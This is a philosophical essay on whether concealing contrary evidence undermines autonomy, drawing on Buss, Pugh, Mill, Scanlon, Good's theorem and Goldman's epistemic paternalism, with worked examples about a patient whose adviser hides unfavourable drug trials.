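Sarah Buss's objection applies even if the drug is useless. A manipulator normally gives his victim certain beliefs, hopes or fears and relies on her to decide, so his plan would fail if she were unable to choose. The adviser's patient considered the drug, judged it worth taking and took it. If autonomy is the ability to make such decisions and act on them, she was exercising it throughout. Her information was poor, but everyone sometimes decides on poor information, and we don't usually say they have stopped governing themselves.

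Buss also disputes the argument that manipulation is an offence against autonomy because an autonomous person would reject it if she knew about it. She points out that manipulation and deception are very common in human relationships, and often harmless and even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love. Someone who hopes to be loved may hide his faults for a while or pretend to be less keen than he is, and the other person may later be glad that he did. An autonomous person could reasonably prefer a life with some manipulation and deception to one in which everybody disclosed everything.

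Buss is right that the patient keeps her capacity to choose, but this capacity is different from effective control. A person has effective control when what she brings about depends on her own aims and standards. The king can choose but lacks effective control, and the ten-trial example shows that something similar happens to the patient. In that example, she takes a drug only if she is at least 75% sure that it works, a threshold that reflects her view of how much risk a cure is worth. The table shows how often she then takes drugs of each kind, if half of them work and she doesn't suspect a filter.

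| | Takes a drug that works | Takes a useless drug | Share of drugs taken that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser reports all ten trials | 38% of the time | 5% of the time | 87% |
| Adviser reports only favourable trials | 99% of the time | 83% of the time | 54% |

She makes her own choice every time and correctly applies her rule to what she hears. But her standard is 75%, and when the adviser filters the results, the drugs she takes work little more than half the time, so her standard no longer controls what she takes. This is a loss even if her current drug works, because she would very probably have taken it even if it didn't.

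Buss could accept the arithmetic and deny that effective control is part of autonomy. The disagreement would then be only partly about what the word means. People who want to govern their own lives usually care about more than going through the steps of deciding, and few of them would be satisfied with the king's position. Buss is still right that the patient is a competent adult who made a decision, and it would be a mistake to treat the patient as someone who can't make one. Concealment therefore reduces the patient's autonomy in this decision but doesn't destroy it.

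Buss's point about romance also holds, but it counts against a broad claim about all manipulation, not a narrower one about systematic concealment. A woman might happily accept that a suitor hid his bad temper on their first few dates, but still object if he made sure she never learned he was married. Someone who agrees with Buss can also criticise the adviser without appealing to autonomy. Patricia Greenspan, for example, argues that the problem with manipulation is that it sets unfair terms of social exchange.

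### Ignorance and concealment

People also lose effective control through bad luck. The nurse's patient hears the same favourable results as the adviser's patient, applies the same rule and takes the same useless drugs. If autonomy depended only on effective control, both patients would have lost the same amount of it, and it would be hard to see why concealment deserved special attention.

One way to distinguish concealment from ordinary ignorance is to say that ordinary ignorance doesn't reduce autonomy at all. T. M. Wilkinson takes this view, asking "who has true beliefs about all their options?" He thinks that false beliefs harm a person's autonomy only if someone deceived her into holding them. Pugh replies that some false beliefs may be compatible with autonomy, but not all are. A man who doesn't realise that a vasectomy will make him infertile has not autonomously decided to have one,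 regardless of whose fault it is. Pugh also describes Maurice, who has motor neurone disease. His doctor tells him only that he will become increasingly weak and that the staff will keep him comfortable, so Maurice concludes that his condition isn't very serious. He can't plan the rest of his life according to his values, even if the doctor meant only to be gentle.

So ignorance can reduce autonomy by itself, and the adviser must do something more to his patient. Pugh compares a person making a decision to the captain of a ship. She may miss her port because she is lost, or because nobody is at the wheel and the wind turns the ship. She may also miss it because a usurper has seized the helm and is steering for his own purposes. Unlike the wind, the usurper is another agent, and Pugh quotes Elinor Mason's remark that another agent "takes the place of 'self' in self-determination".

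Pugh's discussion of coercion offers some support for this idea. Alan is ill and must choose between severe pain and a painkiller that will make his hair fall out. Bernie is healthy, but someone threatens to cause him the same pain unless he takes a drug that will make his hair fall out. Their options are equally bad, yet Alan can decide autonomously and Bernie apparently can't. If it matters whether another person has narrowed someone's options, it plausibly also matters whether another person has narrowed their evidence. Narrowing options and narrowing evidence are not exactly alike, however, because Pugh thinks deception can undermine autonomy without being intentional, while coercion can't.

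Pugh counts this second kind of loss only when someone actually interferes, whereas philosophers in the republican tradition hold that the power to interfere is enough. A sceptic may also suspect that the usurper example shows only that taking another person's place at the helm is wrong, without showing that the captain loses more control to a usurper than she would in a storm.

Such a sceptic can still accept that there is a practical difference. The nurse's patient may read about the unfavourable trials next month, or the nurse may hear of them and telephone her, but the adviser would hide new evidence against the drug too. Pugh makes the related point that people who deceive intentionally often take steps to stop their victims finding out, so the victims would learn the truth in fewer circumstances. Systematic concealment therefore obstructs correction in a way that accidental ignorance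 usually does not. This supports the argument about autonomy better than the comparison with a usurper does, but it applies mainly to standing policies of concealment. If the adviser hid one result once and would have done nothing to keep it hidden, his patient was hardly worse placed than the nurse's.

### What makes the loss greater or smaller

Schwengerer's *Partially Autonomous Belief* discusses Adam Carter's account of autonomous belief, which is useful for thinking about degrees of autonomy. Carter holds that a belief is not autonomous if it was formed in a way that bypassed the person's cognitive competences and, as a result, she can't easily give it up. Exercising a competence requires a suitable situation as well as skill. In one of Carter's cases, a team wants to implant facts about aeronautics in Julian's mind. He may veto any that he doubts, but he may not look anything up, and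 he knows very little about the subject. He is sober and does his best, but Carter thinks the situation prevents him from using his competences properly.

Schwengerer adds that influence can partly bypass a person's competences. A good archer can still hit the target in a breeze, though less reliably than on a calm day. Similarly, in one experiment people were more likely to accept a statement such as "Lima is in Peru" when it was printed in a colour that was easy to read. They relied partly on their knowledge of geography and partly on how easy the statement was to read. The patient is also partly in control of her belief, since she assesses the results that reach her.

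The size of her loss depends first on how much the adviser hides. Suppose the drug is useless and, as is typical for such a drug, four of its ten trials were favourable and six were not. If he reports all ten, she is 31% confident that it works. If he hides two of the failures, she is 50% confident, and if he hides four, 69%. She still refuses the drug, because her standard is 75%. Hiding a fifth failure takes her to 77%, and she accepts it. Concealment can therefore shift someone's beliefs a long way without changing her decision, and leave her one hidden result away from a bad decision. The number of hidden results is a rough guide at best, since one large trial may deserve more weight than several small ones.

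How much a delay in telling the patient matters depends on when she has to act. If a doctor withholds a result for a week when there is nothing to decide, this affects her autonomy very little. If she has an irreversible operation during that week, telling her afterwards will not restore her control over that decision. Longer concealment also gives her time to base other choices on a belief the result might have changed, such as turning down a different treatment or recommending the drug to her sister.

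We should judge the importance of the matter by the person's own aims. Pugh discusses Joel Feinberg's example of Tom Pinch, who is free to do almost anything except the one thing he really wants. Pugh argues that Pinch, despite this freedom, lacks autonomy where it matters to him. Likewise, a doctor who hides one fact about fertility from a woman who wants children can reduce her autonomy more than someone who hides a hundred facts about paint from a customer who doesn't care what colour her shed is.

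Other sources reduce the loss if they are within reach, but it is easy to overestimate how often they are. A person doesn't know what she doesn't know, as Breakey replies to those who would say that the patient is responsible for her own beliefs and could have checked. She had no reason to look further, because the adviser seemed frank and well informed. Pugh accepts that adults have some responsibility to inform themselves, but thinks that patients hand much of it over to their doctors, who know far more than they do. A casual remark that another doctor disagrees would therefore help the patient more than a nearby medical library.

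That remark would help because it would let her notice that something was missing. Carter's condition about giving up a belief is ambiguous here. On one reading, the patient's belief is autonomous because she could easily abandon it if she saw the other trials. This reading seems too lenient, because being able to change her mind is of little use if she never has occasion to. A better test is whether she is likely to come across a reason for doubt. If the adviser's handout lists trials 1, 2, 5 and 9, the gaps give her such a reason, and if she ignores it, she is partly responsible for her ignorance.

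These factors can't be added up into a single score. Hiding a great deal from someone with many other sources of information may do less damage than hiding one fact that nobody else knows.

### Which influences people object to

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, surveyed Americans about when they regard an influence as undue, meaning that it undermines a person's control over her decision. Each respondent read one short story and imagined being the person in it. In a voting story (403 respondents in the analysis), a man persuades them not to vote for the mayor, either by giving reasons or without giving any. He is either a close friend who shares their worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview they don't know. In a healthy-eating story (428 respondents), a phone app from a local health centre changes what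 they eat, either by texting them reasons or by flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. They either use the centre regularly and are confident that its aims match their interests, or have never used it and don't know whether its aims match.

Respondents then rated, from 1 to 100, how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was. The table gives the approximate differences in points, calculated from the published regression results.

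| Comparison | Objectionable | Manipulative | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons rather than none, voting | 30 lower | 18 lower | 26 higher |
| Reasons rather than none, eating | 14 lower | 22 lower | 8 higher |
| Trusted rather than unknown source, voting | 14 lower | 15 lower | 16 higher |
| Trusted rather than unknown source, eating | 22 lower | 18 lower | 28 higher |

People objected less when the influencer gave reasons, as most philosophers would expect, but they also cared a great deal about who the influencer was. In the eating story, they found subliminal pictures from a trusted centre somewhat less objectionable, and more welcome, than reasoned messages from an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, with 382 respondents, sharing a worldview with the influencer made the influence about 15 points less objectionable, and familiarity alone made it about 8 points less objectionable.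 Respondents who described themselves as individualists were no less tolerant of trusted sources than the others.

Niker and colleagues conclude that ordinary people have a fairly social conception of autonomy, on which influence from a trusted source need not reduce a person's control. That is a reasonable interpretation, but respondents rated the influence, not how much control they would have over the decision. They may also have assumed that a like-minded source would have good reasons even if it gave none. In the eating story, the subliminal pictures, unlike the messages, were hidden and offered no reasons, so either feature could explain the objections. The main analysis left out people who misunderstood which version they were reading, though including them gave similar results.

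None of the stories involved concealed evidence. The adviser gives his patient reasons, and if she trusts him, his advice has the two features that respondents found most acceptable. They might judge him very differently if they knew about the trials he left out. Researchers could test this by giving all respondents the same reasons from the same friend, and telling only half of them that he had withheld some true reasons on the other side.

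## Why does exposure to contrary evidence matter, and when may it be withheld?

The adviser might say in his defence that the unfavourable trials would only have confused his patient. Judges make the same defence with more success when they keep true information from juries, as do teachers who leave things out for young children and health officials who reduce a page of findings to one sentence. Whether they are entitled to do so depends partly on what people gain from hearing evidence against something they believe or are about to believe.

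### Mill's arguments for hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of those gains in *On Liberty* (1859). As The Victorian Web explains, he no longer thought it necessary to argue that free expression protects citizens from corrupt and tyrannical governments. He was more worried about the pressure of public opinion, and held that all mankind would be no more justified in silencing one dissenter than the dissenter would be in silencing them. He argued mainly from what everyone else loses by silencing the dissenter.

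People who silence a dissenter may lose the truth, because he may be right. If they silence him because they are sure he is wrong, they treat their own certainty as infallible. Doctors and governments also have to act on beliefs that could be mistaken. Mill argued that they can reasonably do so, without claiming infallibility, when critics have had every opportunity to refute those beliefs and have failed. Anyone who silences the critics removes that reason for confidence. A patient whose adviser would hide evidence against a drug can't take comfort in having heard none.

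Even a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth. Suppose a sceptic says a drug is useless, citing a trial in patients over 70. He may be wrong about the drug in general but right about older patients, and a doctor who dismisses him will go on prescribing it to them.

Mill thought that people need to hear an accepted opinion challenged even if it is entirely true, because otherwise they won't understand the grounds for it: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He wanted objections to come from people who believe them, since a teacher who rejects an objection is unlikely to put it at its strongest. He added that an opinion nobody disputes tends to become a formula that people repeat without it affecting how they feel or act.

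The argument about understanding is the hardest to apply generally. Few people who wash their hands could explain the case against the germ theory of disease. Nobody has time to master both sides of every question, so Mill's standard is more reasonable for beliefs that are central to someone's life, or for which she is responsible, than for everything she believes.

### Scanlon and Strauss on the listener's autonomy

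In 1972 Thomas Scanlon defended free expression without relying on the claim that discussion leads to the truth. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his principle says that two kinds of harm can't justify a government in restricting speech. Listeners may come to have false beliefs, or they may do something harmful merely because the speech convinced them that it was worth doing. A government therefore can't ban a pamphlet against a tax on the ground that it might persuade readers to stop paying. It can ban a recipe for making nerve gas at home, Scanlon's own example, because the recipe gives people a means of doing harm rather than a reason to do it.

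Scanlon derived the principle from the idea that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person must see herself as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. She can accept a duty to obey laws she disagrees with, but if she let the state withhold arguments from her because they might convince her, she would be giving up the judgement that makes her autonomous.

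False advertising is a problem for this view because laws against it exist to prevent false beliefs, and Scanlon's principle seems to forbid such laws. Yet *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) points out that theories of free speech based on autonomy tend to support restrictions on deception, at least when the aim is to preserve the audience's autonomy. Scanlon later gave up the argument, calling autonomy "notoriously vague and slippery" as a basis for judging restrictions, and appealed instead to speakers' and audiences' interests in speech.

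Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, defends a narrower version. American courts generally don't let the government suppress speech on the grounds that it might persuade people to do something harmful. Strauss calls this the persuasion principle and bases it on autonomy. He argues that a government that suppresses a persuasive argument resembles a liar, since both control what people do by controlling what they can reason with. He allows exceptions when following the principle would have consequences that are too severe.

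Strauss also concedes that the persuasion principle has a libertarian bias, because it counts only wrongs the government commits. A private adviser who hides trial results interferes with his patient's reasoning much as a censor would, but the principle doesn't apply to him. Scanlon and Strauss can help explain why concealment is objectionable, but they don't show that the law should prohibit it whenever a private person does it.

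### Being right and deciding for oneself

Mill's arguments from fallibility and partial truth are about whether people end up with true beliefs. They would lose most of their force if a perfectly reliable censor removed only what was false or misleading. Scanlon's argument would not, because the censor would still be deciding what people may consider.

The benevolent expert shows how these two values can conflict, because his patient may be right more often if he filters her evidence than if she judges all of it herself. She still decides for herself whom to trust if she knowingly chooses the filter, but not if he imposes it secretly. Someone who cares only about accuracy will see no difference between the two arrangements, because she gains accuracy either way.

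Defenders of withholding evidence usually argue that it makes people's beliefs more accurate, while critics usually appeal to autonomy. But critics can also dispute the claim about accuracy, because there is a mathematical argument that more evidence improves accuracy.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer described a bettor wondering whether a horse called Eclipse will win a race. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many more. If each probability is correct for the evidence it uses, it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the statistician I. J. Good answered this in a 1967 note. Good proved that, for a rational person, making a free observation before a decision never lowers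 the decision's expected value and may raise it.

Suppose a patient takes a drug only if she is at least 75% sure that it works. This is the right rule if a working drug is worth 1 to her, a useless one is worth -3 because of its side effects, and refusing is worth 0. She starts out 50% sure.

- Deciding now: taking the drug is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so she refuses and gets 0.
- Deciding after a free test that is always right: she takes the drug only if it works, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

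Weaker evidence is worth less. Hearing all ten trials in the earlier example is worth about 0.11 to her. Hearing a single trial makes her neither better nor worse off, because even a favourable result would leave her only 60% sure and she would still refuse.

The proof relies on the fact that she can always ignore what she learns. Write f(j, k) for the value of option j if result k occurs, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

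Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left she sees each result and then picks the best option for it, while on the right she picks one option for all results. Choosing separately can't do worse on average, since she can still choose the same option every time.

Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell traces another forerunner to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the result to people whose evidence is itself uncertain, such as someone who glimpses a test result in poor light.

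The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A run of bad luck in the trials may put the patient off a drug that works. It concerns what she should expect beforehand, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, including time and worry.
- She chooses whatever has the highest expected value by her own lights.
- She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and so knows how likely each result would be if the drug worked and if it didn't.
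- Looking at the evidence doesn't affect how well her options turn out.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers the conclusion clearly false if it is meant to hold without restriction. For example, someone deciding whether to read a detective novel could find out for free who the murderer is, but that would spoil the book.

Filtered evidence can be worse than none. If the adviser reports only the favourable trials and the patient thinks they are the only trials, the expected value of her decision falls from 0 to about −0.76. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because she is wrong about how likely she was to hear those results. If she understood the filter, she could use or ignore his report, so it couldn't lower the expected value of her decision.

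People can also misread evidence that nobody has filtered. Suppose a patient is 90% sure that a drug works, and that taking it is worth 1 if it works and −3 if it doesn't. The expected value of taking it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A rational patient who hears the results of all ten trials can expect about 0.67. But a nervous patient who refuses any drug that has failed even one trial will refuse almost every drug that works, since a working drug succeeds in all ten trials less than 1% of the time. The free evidence lowers her expected value from 0.6 to almost zero, so she might be better off if someone hid the trials from her.

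### Balanced briefings and false balance

Whether people misread evidence depends partly on how they receive it. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think under better conditions. Organisers survey a random sample, give them briefing materials that supporters of rival positions have checked, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. A comparison group that didn't take part shows how far opinions would have moved anyway. If support for a policy rose from 40% to 55% among participants but from 40% to 42% in the comparison group, the event would account for about 13 points.

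A result like that would suggest that ordinary people respond to arguments when they have time to consider them. It would show that they had moved towards the truth only if the organisers also tested their knowledge of facts on which the policy depends. The participants might also be responding to each other's company, or to the way the briefing divides the issue into sides. The method works only if the briefing is fair, and somebody has to choose which evidence to include.

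Giving each side equal space can mislead people when the evidence is unequal, a problem called false balance. Suppose that 97 out of 100 experts accept a claim, and a television programme invites one supporter and one critic. If a viewer assumes that the producers picked two experts at random, the pairing is strong evidence that experts are divided. A random pair would include one from each side half the time if experts were evenly split, but only about 6% of the time if they were split 97 to 3, so she should increase her odds of an even split, relative to a 97–3 split, almost ninefold. If she knows that the programme always invites one guest from each side, she should conclude only that at least one expert is a critic.

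The viewer has heard contrary evidence but has still been misled, because nobody told her how the producers selected it. A presenter could largely solve the problem by saying how many experts hold each view, though people may not make full use of such information. In *Bad Beliefs*, Gadsby reviews experiments on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful because they have seen it before. The effect persists even when the statement is labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people busy with another task came to believe statements the experimenters had told them were false.

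These findings are a reason not to repeat falsehoods unnecessarily, even to correct them. They provide weaker support for concealing true contrary evidence, since a person can't account for a trial she has never heard of. But they count against the idea that more exposure always leaves people better informed.

### Why not simply defer?

If people misread evidence so easily, they might do better to leave it to experts. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of drugs, a patient who studies the same trials is right about 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 38% of drugs, and the expert will be right in 83% of those cases. If the patient wants only to be right, she should accept his verdict whenever they disagree, so she gains nothing by reading the trials.

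In a 2021 book, Neil Levy makes a more general case for deference. According to Gadsby's summary, Levy argues that people acquire most of their knowledge by picking up beliefs from those they trust, usually without noticing, and that this is rational because what trusted people say is good evidence. On this view, beliefs that conflict with expert opinion, such as the belief that vaccines are unsafe, mostly arise because someone has polluted the environment with misleading testimony. Teaching people to reason better won't help much, since they don't form beliefs about complicated matters by reasoning alone. Teaching them to choose better sources won't help much either, because clever frauds are hard to tell from experts. Levy concludes that governments and institutions should clean up the pollution.

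Gadsby doubts that people are always responding to evidence in such cases. When workers keep the default pension contribution in their contracts, Levy treats the default as an implicit recommendation. Gadsby suggests telling the workers that someone had picked the default at random. If they still kept it, they weren't treating it as evidence. He also thinks individuals can do more than Levy allows, since it is often easy to recognise a bad source of information.

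Levy's case for deference is sound for much of what people believe, but it doesn't justify the adviser. Someone who defers needs evidence of whether her adviser is reliable, such as his record and whether other doctors disagree with him, even if she doesn't need the details of every trial.

Experts also need people who are willing to contradict them. Gadsby writes that President Lyndon Johnson was known for firing people who disagreed with him, so fewer and fewer of the people around him told him what they really thought. Johnson had plenty of expert advice, but he had made it unreliable. A patient who defers to the medical profession relies on doctors to hear evidence that she doesn't, and to change their minds when it contradicts their views.

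### Goldman's defence of epistemic paternalism

Epistemic paternalism means controlling what someone learns, without consulting her, to improve her beliefs. Alvin Goldman coined the term in 1991. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* reports that he applied it whenever someone who controls communication substitutes his own judgement for the audience's to improve their beliefs, and that he thought this was at least sometimes desirable.

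Goldman began from the widely accepted rule that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence. He rejected a second rule that may seem to follow from it, that someone who controls the evidence another person needs to answer a question should share everything relevant that he easily can. Judges, for example, keep hearsay and details of a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who may give such evidence too much weight. A jury that hears less may therefore reach the correct verdict more often. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the jurors Goldman had in mind don't weigh evidence as the theorem requires.

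The strength of this defence depends on why better beliefs are valuable. Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that their value must lie either in the person's wellbeing or in something distinctively epistemic, such as knowledge for its own sake, and that both options raise problems for Goldman's view. If the adviser says that a true belief about the drug will help his patient recover, he is defending ordinary medical paternalism, which most doctors now reject. If he says the belief is valuable in itself, he needs to explain why she should care about it more than about having made up her own mind. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is more sympathetic to Goldman but argues that he focused too much on true belief, and that other epistemic achievements also have special value. If understanding is one of them, Mill's patient may be worse off with a true belief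 that she can't defend.

In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi raises a practical objection that doesn't rely on autonomy. He imagines that Mustard knows Wadsworth murdered Green and wants to convince Peacock. Someone saw Scarlett, Green's former wife, leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard doesn't mention this because he fears Peacock will make too much of it, given the bitter divorce. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But she knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Mustard had mentioned the sighting, Peacock would also have worked out that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud.

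Joshi calls such side effects epistemic spillovers. To avoid them, the person withholding evidence must know that his own conclusion is true, what else his listener knows, and what she might use the evidence for. If the adviser hides a failed trial to avoid putting his patient off a good drug, he may also hide a finding that the drug makes people drowsy, which matters if she drives a bus. Joshi accepts that a true belief about the murder might matter more than one about the fraud, so spillovers are a reason against withholding evidence but not always a decisive one.

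Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, agrees with Goldman about withholding evidence from juries but doesn't want to extend the practice much further. He imagines a man who overhears a library visitor say she wants to learn about the Vietnam War and hides an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. The man may have helped her, but her interests may turn to war photography or the battles her father fought in as she reads, and the unreliable book might have been a good place to start. He could have found this out by talking to her. Jurors differ from her because the court gives them a fixed question to answer, which also makes spillovers less of a problem.

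People who withhold evidence must also be right, and taking on the job of persuading others can make that less likely. In experiments that Gadsby reports, researchers assigned people to prosecute or defend a fictional man accused of embezzlement. Those assigned to defend him came to think him more likely to be innocent, although both groups had seen the same evidence and nobody had yet argued a case. They had only prepared for a game in which they would press a key when a particular word appeared. Incentives to be accurate didn't remove the effect. An adviser who has decided to promote a drug may therefore become surer that the unfavourable trials are flukes, without learning anything new about them.

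### Juries, children and known advocates

Like the adviser, a judge who excludes evidence from a jury is a trusted person withholding true and relevant evidence. But Breakey notes that courts tell jurors about the restrictions, so jurors know that lawyers may be leaving things out. He adds that jurors mainly want to reach the right verdict and would probably agree to rules that help them. The judge also excludes evidence based on its kind, whichever verdict she prefers. A rule against hearsay applies to both sides, whereas the adviser excludes whatever counts against the drug. The rule about past crimes does tend to favour defendants, but it is public, lawyers can dispute how the judge applies it, and a higher court can review her decision.

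Some rules withhold evidence for reasons other than accuracy. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz 2024) discusses an apparent conflict between the duty to use all one's evidence and political demands. Schurz's example, in an earlier version of the paper, is a job applicant's sex. Using this information might help an employer predict performance slightly better, but the applicant has a claim to fair treatment that doesn't depend on how accurate the employer's predictions are. If the law openly forbids the employer to ask, he isn't a victim of concealment.

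Teachers leave some material out of lessons for young children partly because it might mislead them. Breakey thinks this is usually permissible even without the children's agreement, because children have a weaker claim to decide for themselves and good teaching gradually enables them to judge what their teachers did. He adopts David Godden's suggestion that epistemic paternalism is justified if it leaves the person able to understand and endorse it later. A history teacher who leaves the worst atrocities out of a lesson for seven-year-olds can expect them to endorse that choice at seventeen, but not if the teacher leaves out every atrocity the pupils' own country committed and later teachers do the same. Breakey also warns that former pupils may resent not having learned something they considered relevant even as children.

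An open advocate, such as a barrister or a car dealer, is not a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense. But Breakey also describes cases where expectations are unclear. Newspaper columnists often have an obvious political position, but fair-minded ones discuss good arguments against it, so readers may not know what to expect. A woman who buys a car from a dealer who is her best friend may expect candour she wouldn't expect from another dealer. An advocate who knows that his listener trusts him as an impartial friend can't use his job to excuse withholding contrary evidence.

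Knowing that a speaker is an advocate does not remove all the harm, because the listener may still not know how much the advocate has left out. In court, the opposing lawyer supplies the missing evidence. A car buyer who has no one to argue the other side needs reviews, an independent inspection or a legal right to see the car's service record.

### Limited time and public health messages

People's attention is limited even when information is freely available. Simpson, drawing on work by Jane Friedman, observes that gathering new evidence takes time away from remembering or thinking through what one already knows. A doctor who recited every result from every trial would leave her patient worse informed than one who picked out the important findings.

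A speaker who leaves something out for lack of time isn't concealing it, but Breakey points out that this excuse gets weaker as a conversation goes on, or when the speaker addresses the same person repeatedly. Joshi proposes that experts give a representative summary, from which people can draw their own conclusions on the questions that interest them. The adviser could easily give one, since "Six of the ten trials were favourable" takes less time to say than a description of the six favourable trials. A lack of time therefore can't explain why he chose the more misleading version.

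Public health messages are harder because officials address millions of people at once, and some will misunderstand almost any message. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 100,000, while the disease puts one in 500 in hospital. Officials may fear that many people will remember only the reaction. They could leave it off the poster and describe it, with both figures, in a leaflet that everyone receives before the injection. People would then have the information when they need it, whereas leaving the reaction out of the leaflet as well would conceal it from them.

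Stephen John defended a stronger position in 2018, using climate science as his main example. He argued that most people have an idealised picture of how scientists work, so when they see ordinary practices, such as leaving out some data sets, they wrongly conclude that the results are unreliable. The publication of climate scientists' private emails in the "climategate" controversy had this effect. John concluded that scientists needn't always be open about such practices, because what they owe the public ultimately depends on what will improve the public's beliefs.

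Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. Unlike a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, which everyone knows about, the policy John recommends would have to be secret. It would also leave the idealised picture in place, so people would make the same mistake the next time they saw scientists at work. He thinks scientists should listen to the public's concerns before dismissing them as irrational, though he doesn't require them to discuss every piece of pseudoscience.

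John's argument also depends on the secret lasting. Suppose that 80% of people would take a vaccine if officials mentioned a rare reaction and 85% would if officials hid it, but only 70% would if people discovered that it had been hidden. Hiding the reaction would then lower expected uptake if the chance of discovery were greater than one in three, even before counting the damage to later campaigns. A real health department's odds could be better or worse, but its estimate of the benefit of hiding the reaction would be incomplete without the risk of discovery. Breakey allows that rare, urgent cases with very high stakes might justify withholding evidence, much as they might justify violating other rights.

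### A test for withholding evidence

Three questions help to distinguish legitimate selection from the adviser's kind.

1. Did the person expect the selection, or did someone tell her about it? What she needs to know about is the policy, not the evidence itself. Patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and so they know that someone is withholding something, what kind of thing it is and why.
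2. Would the selection still serve its purpose if she knew about it? This is Breakey's sunlight test. The adviser fails it, but jurors can do their work knowing that the judge has excluded some evidence.
3. Can she get the rest elsewhere? It must be realistic for her to do so before she has to act, and she must have some reason to look.

The table applies these questions to some of the cases.

| | Expected or disclosed? | Works if disclosed? | Rest available? |
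|---|---|---|---|
| Judge excludes hearsay | Yes | Yes | Not to jurors, but to the lawyers and a higher court |
| Dealer praises a car | Usually | Mostly | Often, from reviews or an inspection |
| Poster refers readers to a full leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists hide how they work | No | No | Only through leaks or outside investigation |
| Adviser hides unfavourable trials | No | No | Not easily, and she has no reason to look |

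A "no" to the second question is the most serious. A "no" to the third matters less if someone else can check the excluded evidence on her behalf, as a higher court can for a jury. Young children can't yet judge a policy of selection, so Godden's question about later endorsement suits them better than this test. An official who withholds evidence in an emergency, knowing that he fails the test, can at least record what he withheld and set a date for publishing it.

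## Can desires be manipulated by concealing evidence?

The adviser changes what his patient wants by changing what she believes. She wants the drug because she thinks it works, and would stop wanting it if she learned that it didn't. But people also want some things for their own sake, such as a quiet life or the respect of their neighbours. Philosophers disagree about whether desires, like beliefs, can be mistaken. If they can't, there may be no evidence against wanting something for its own sake, and so nothing for a manipulator to conceal.

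### Consequences, alternatives and associations

Most desires depend partly on beliefs about means and consequences. Suppose a man wants to move to a seaside town because he thinks the air will help his asthma. An estate agent knows that a factory makes the air there worse than the air where he lives now, but she keeps quiet so that he will buy a house. She has shaped his desire by concealing evidence. Even desires based on taste usually involve a prediction. Someone who wants to try a new restaurant expects to enjoy the food, and a friend who hides its terrible reviews is concealing evidence against that expectation.

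Sellers often leave out facts of this kind. Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer* introduces an essay in which Tibor Machan defends them against Burton Leiser, who complains that merchants conceal truths without lying, for example by not mentioning that another shop sells the same product for far less. Machan replies that an honest merchant owes his customers no such help, just as philosophers applying for jobs don't list their rejected articles. This defence is reasonable for prices, because customers know that a seller is promoting his own goods and can look elsewhere. It is much weaker in the factory case if the buyer has no reason to suspect that the factory is there.

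Concealment can also shape desires by hiding alternatives, since nobody can want a life she has never heard of. Jon Elster described a related effect in which people stop wanting what they think they can't have, usually without noticing. He illustrated it with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called these desires adaptive preferences and distinguished them from those of people who deliberately learn to be content with what they have.

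Suppose a girl stops wanting to be a doctor because she believes that medical schools don't admit women. If they do admit women, and her family has hidden this from her, her family has changed what she wants by concealing evidence. If the schools do exclude women, her family could tell her everything and she might still give up the ambition. The exclusion may wrong her badly, but nobody has concealed evidence from her.

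Some influences on desire use no evidence. For years, a brewer shows its beer next to friends laughing on a beach. Viewers start to want the beer, although they know it doesn't come with friends. In a 1995 paper that Aylsworth discusses in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Robert Noggle calls the mental states behind such desires quasi-beliefs. They prompt desires and actions as beliefs do, but people wouldn't assert them and don't form or control them by weighing evidence. Telling viewers that beer doesn't bring friendship won't help, because they already believe it. The brewer may also be hiding something, such as the calorie count, but the association doesn't depend on that.

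The proposal about concealed evidence applies when someone withholds facts about consequences or hides a real alternative, but not to repeated association. A defender can accept this, as with nagging, and say that association needs a different test.

### Can a desire be correct?

David Hume thought that a desire can't be true or false, and that reason can criticise it only when it rests on a false belief. On this view, evidence bears only on the beliefs connected with a desire, so the estate agent can mislead the buyer about how to get relief from his asthma, but nobody can mislead him about whether relief is worth wanting.

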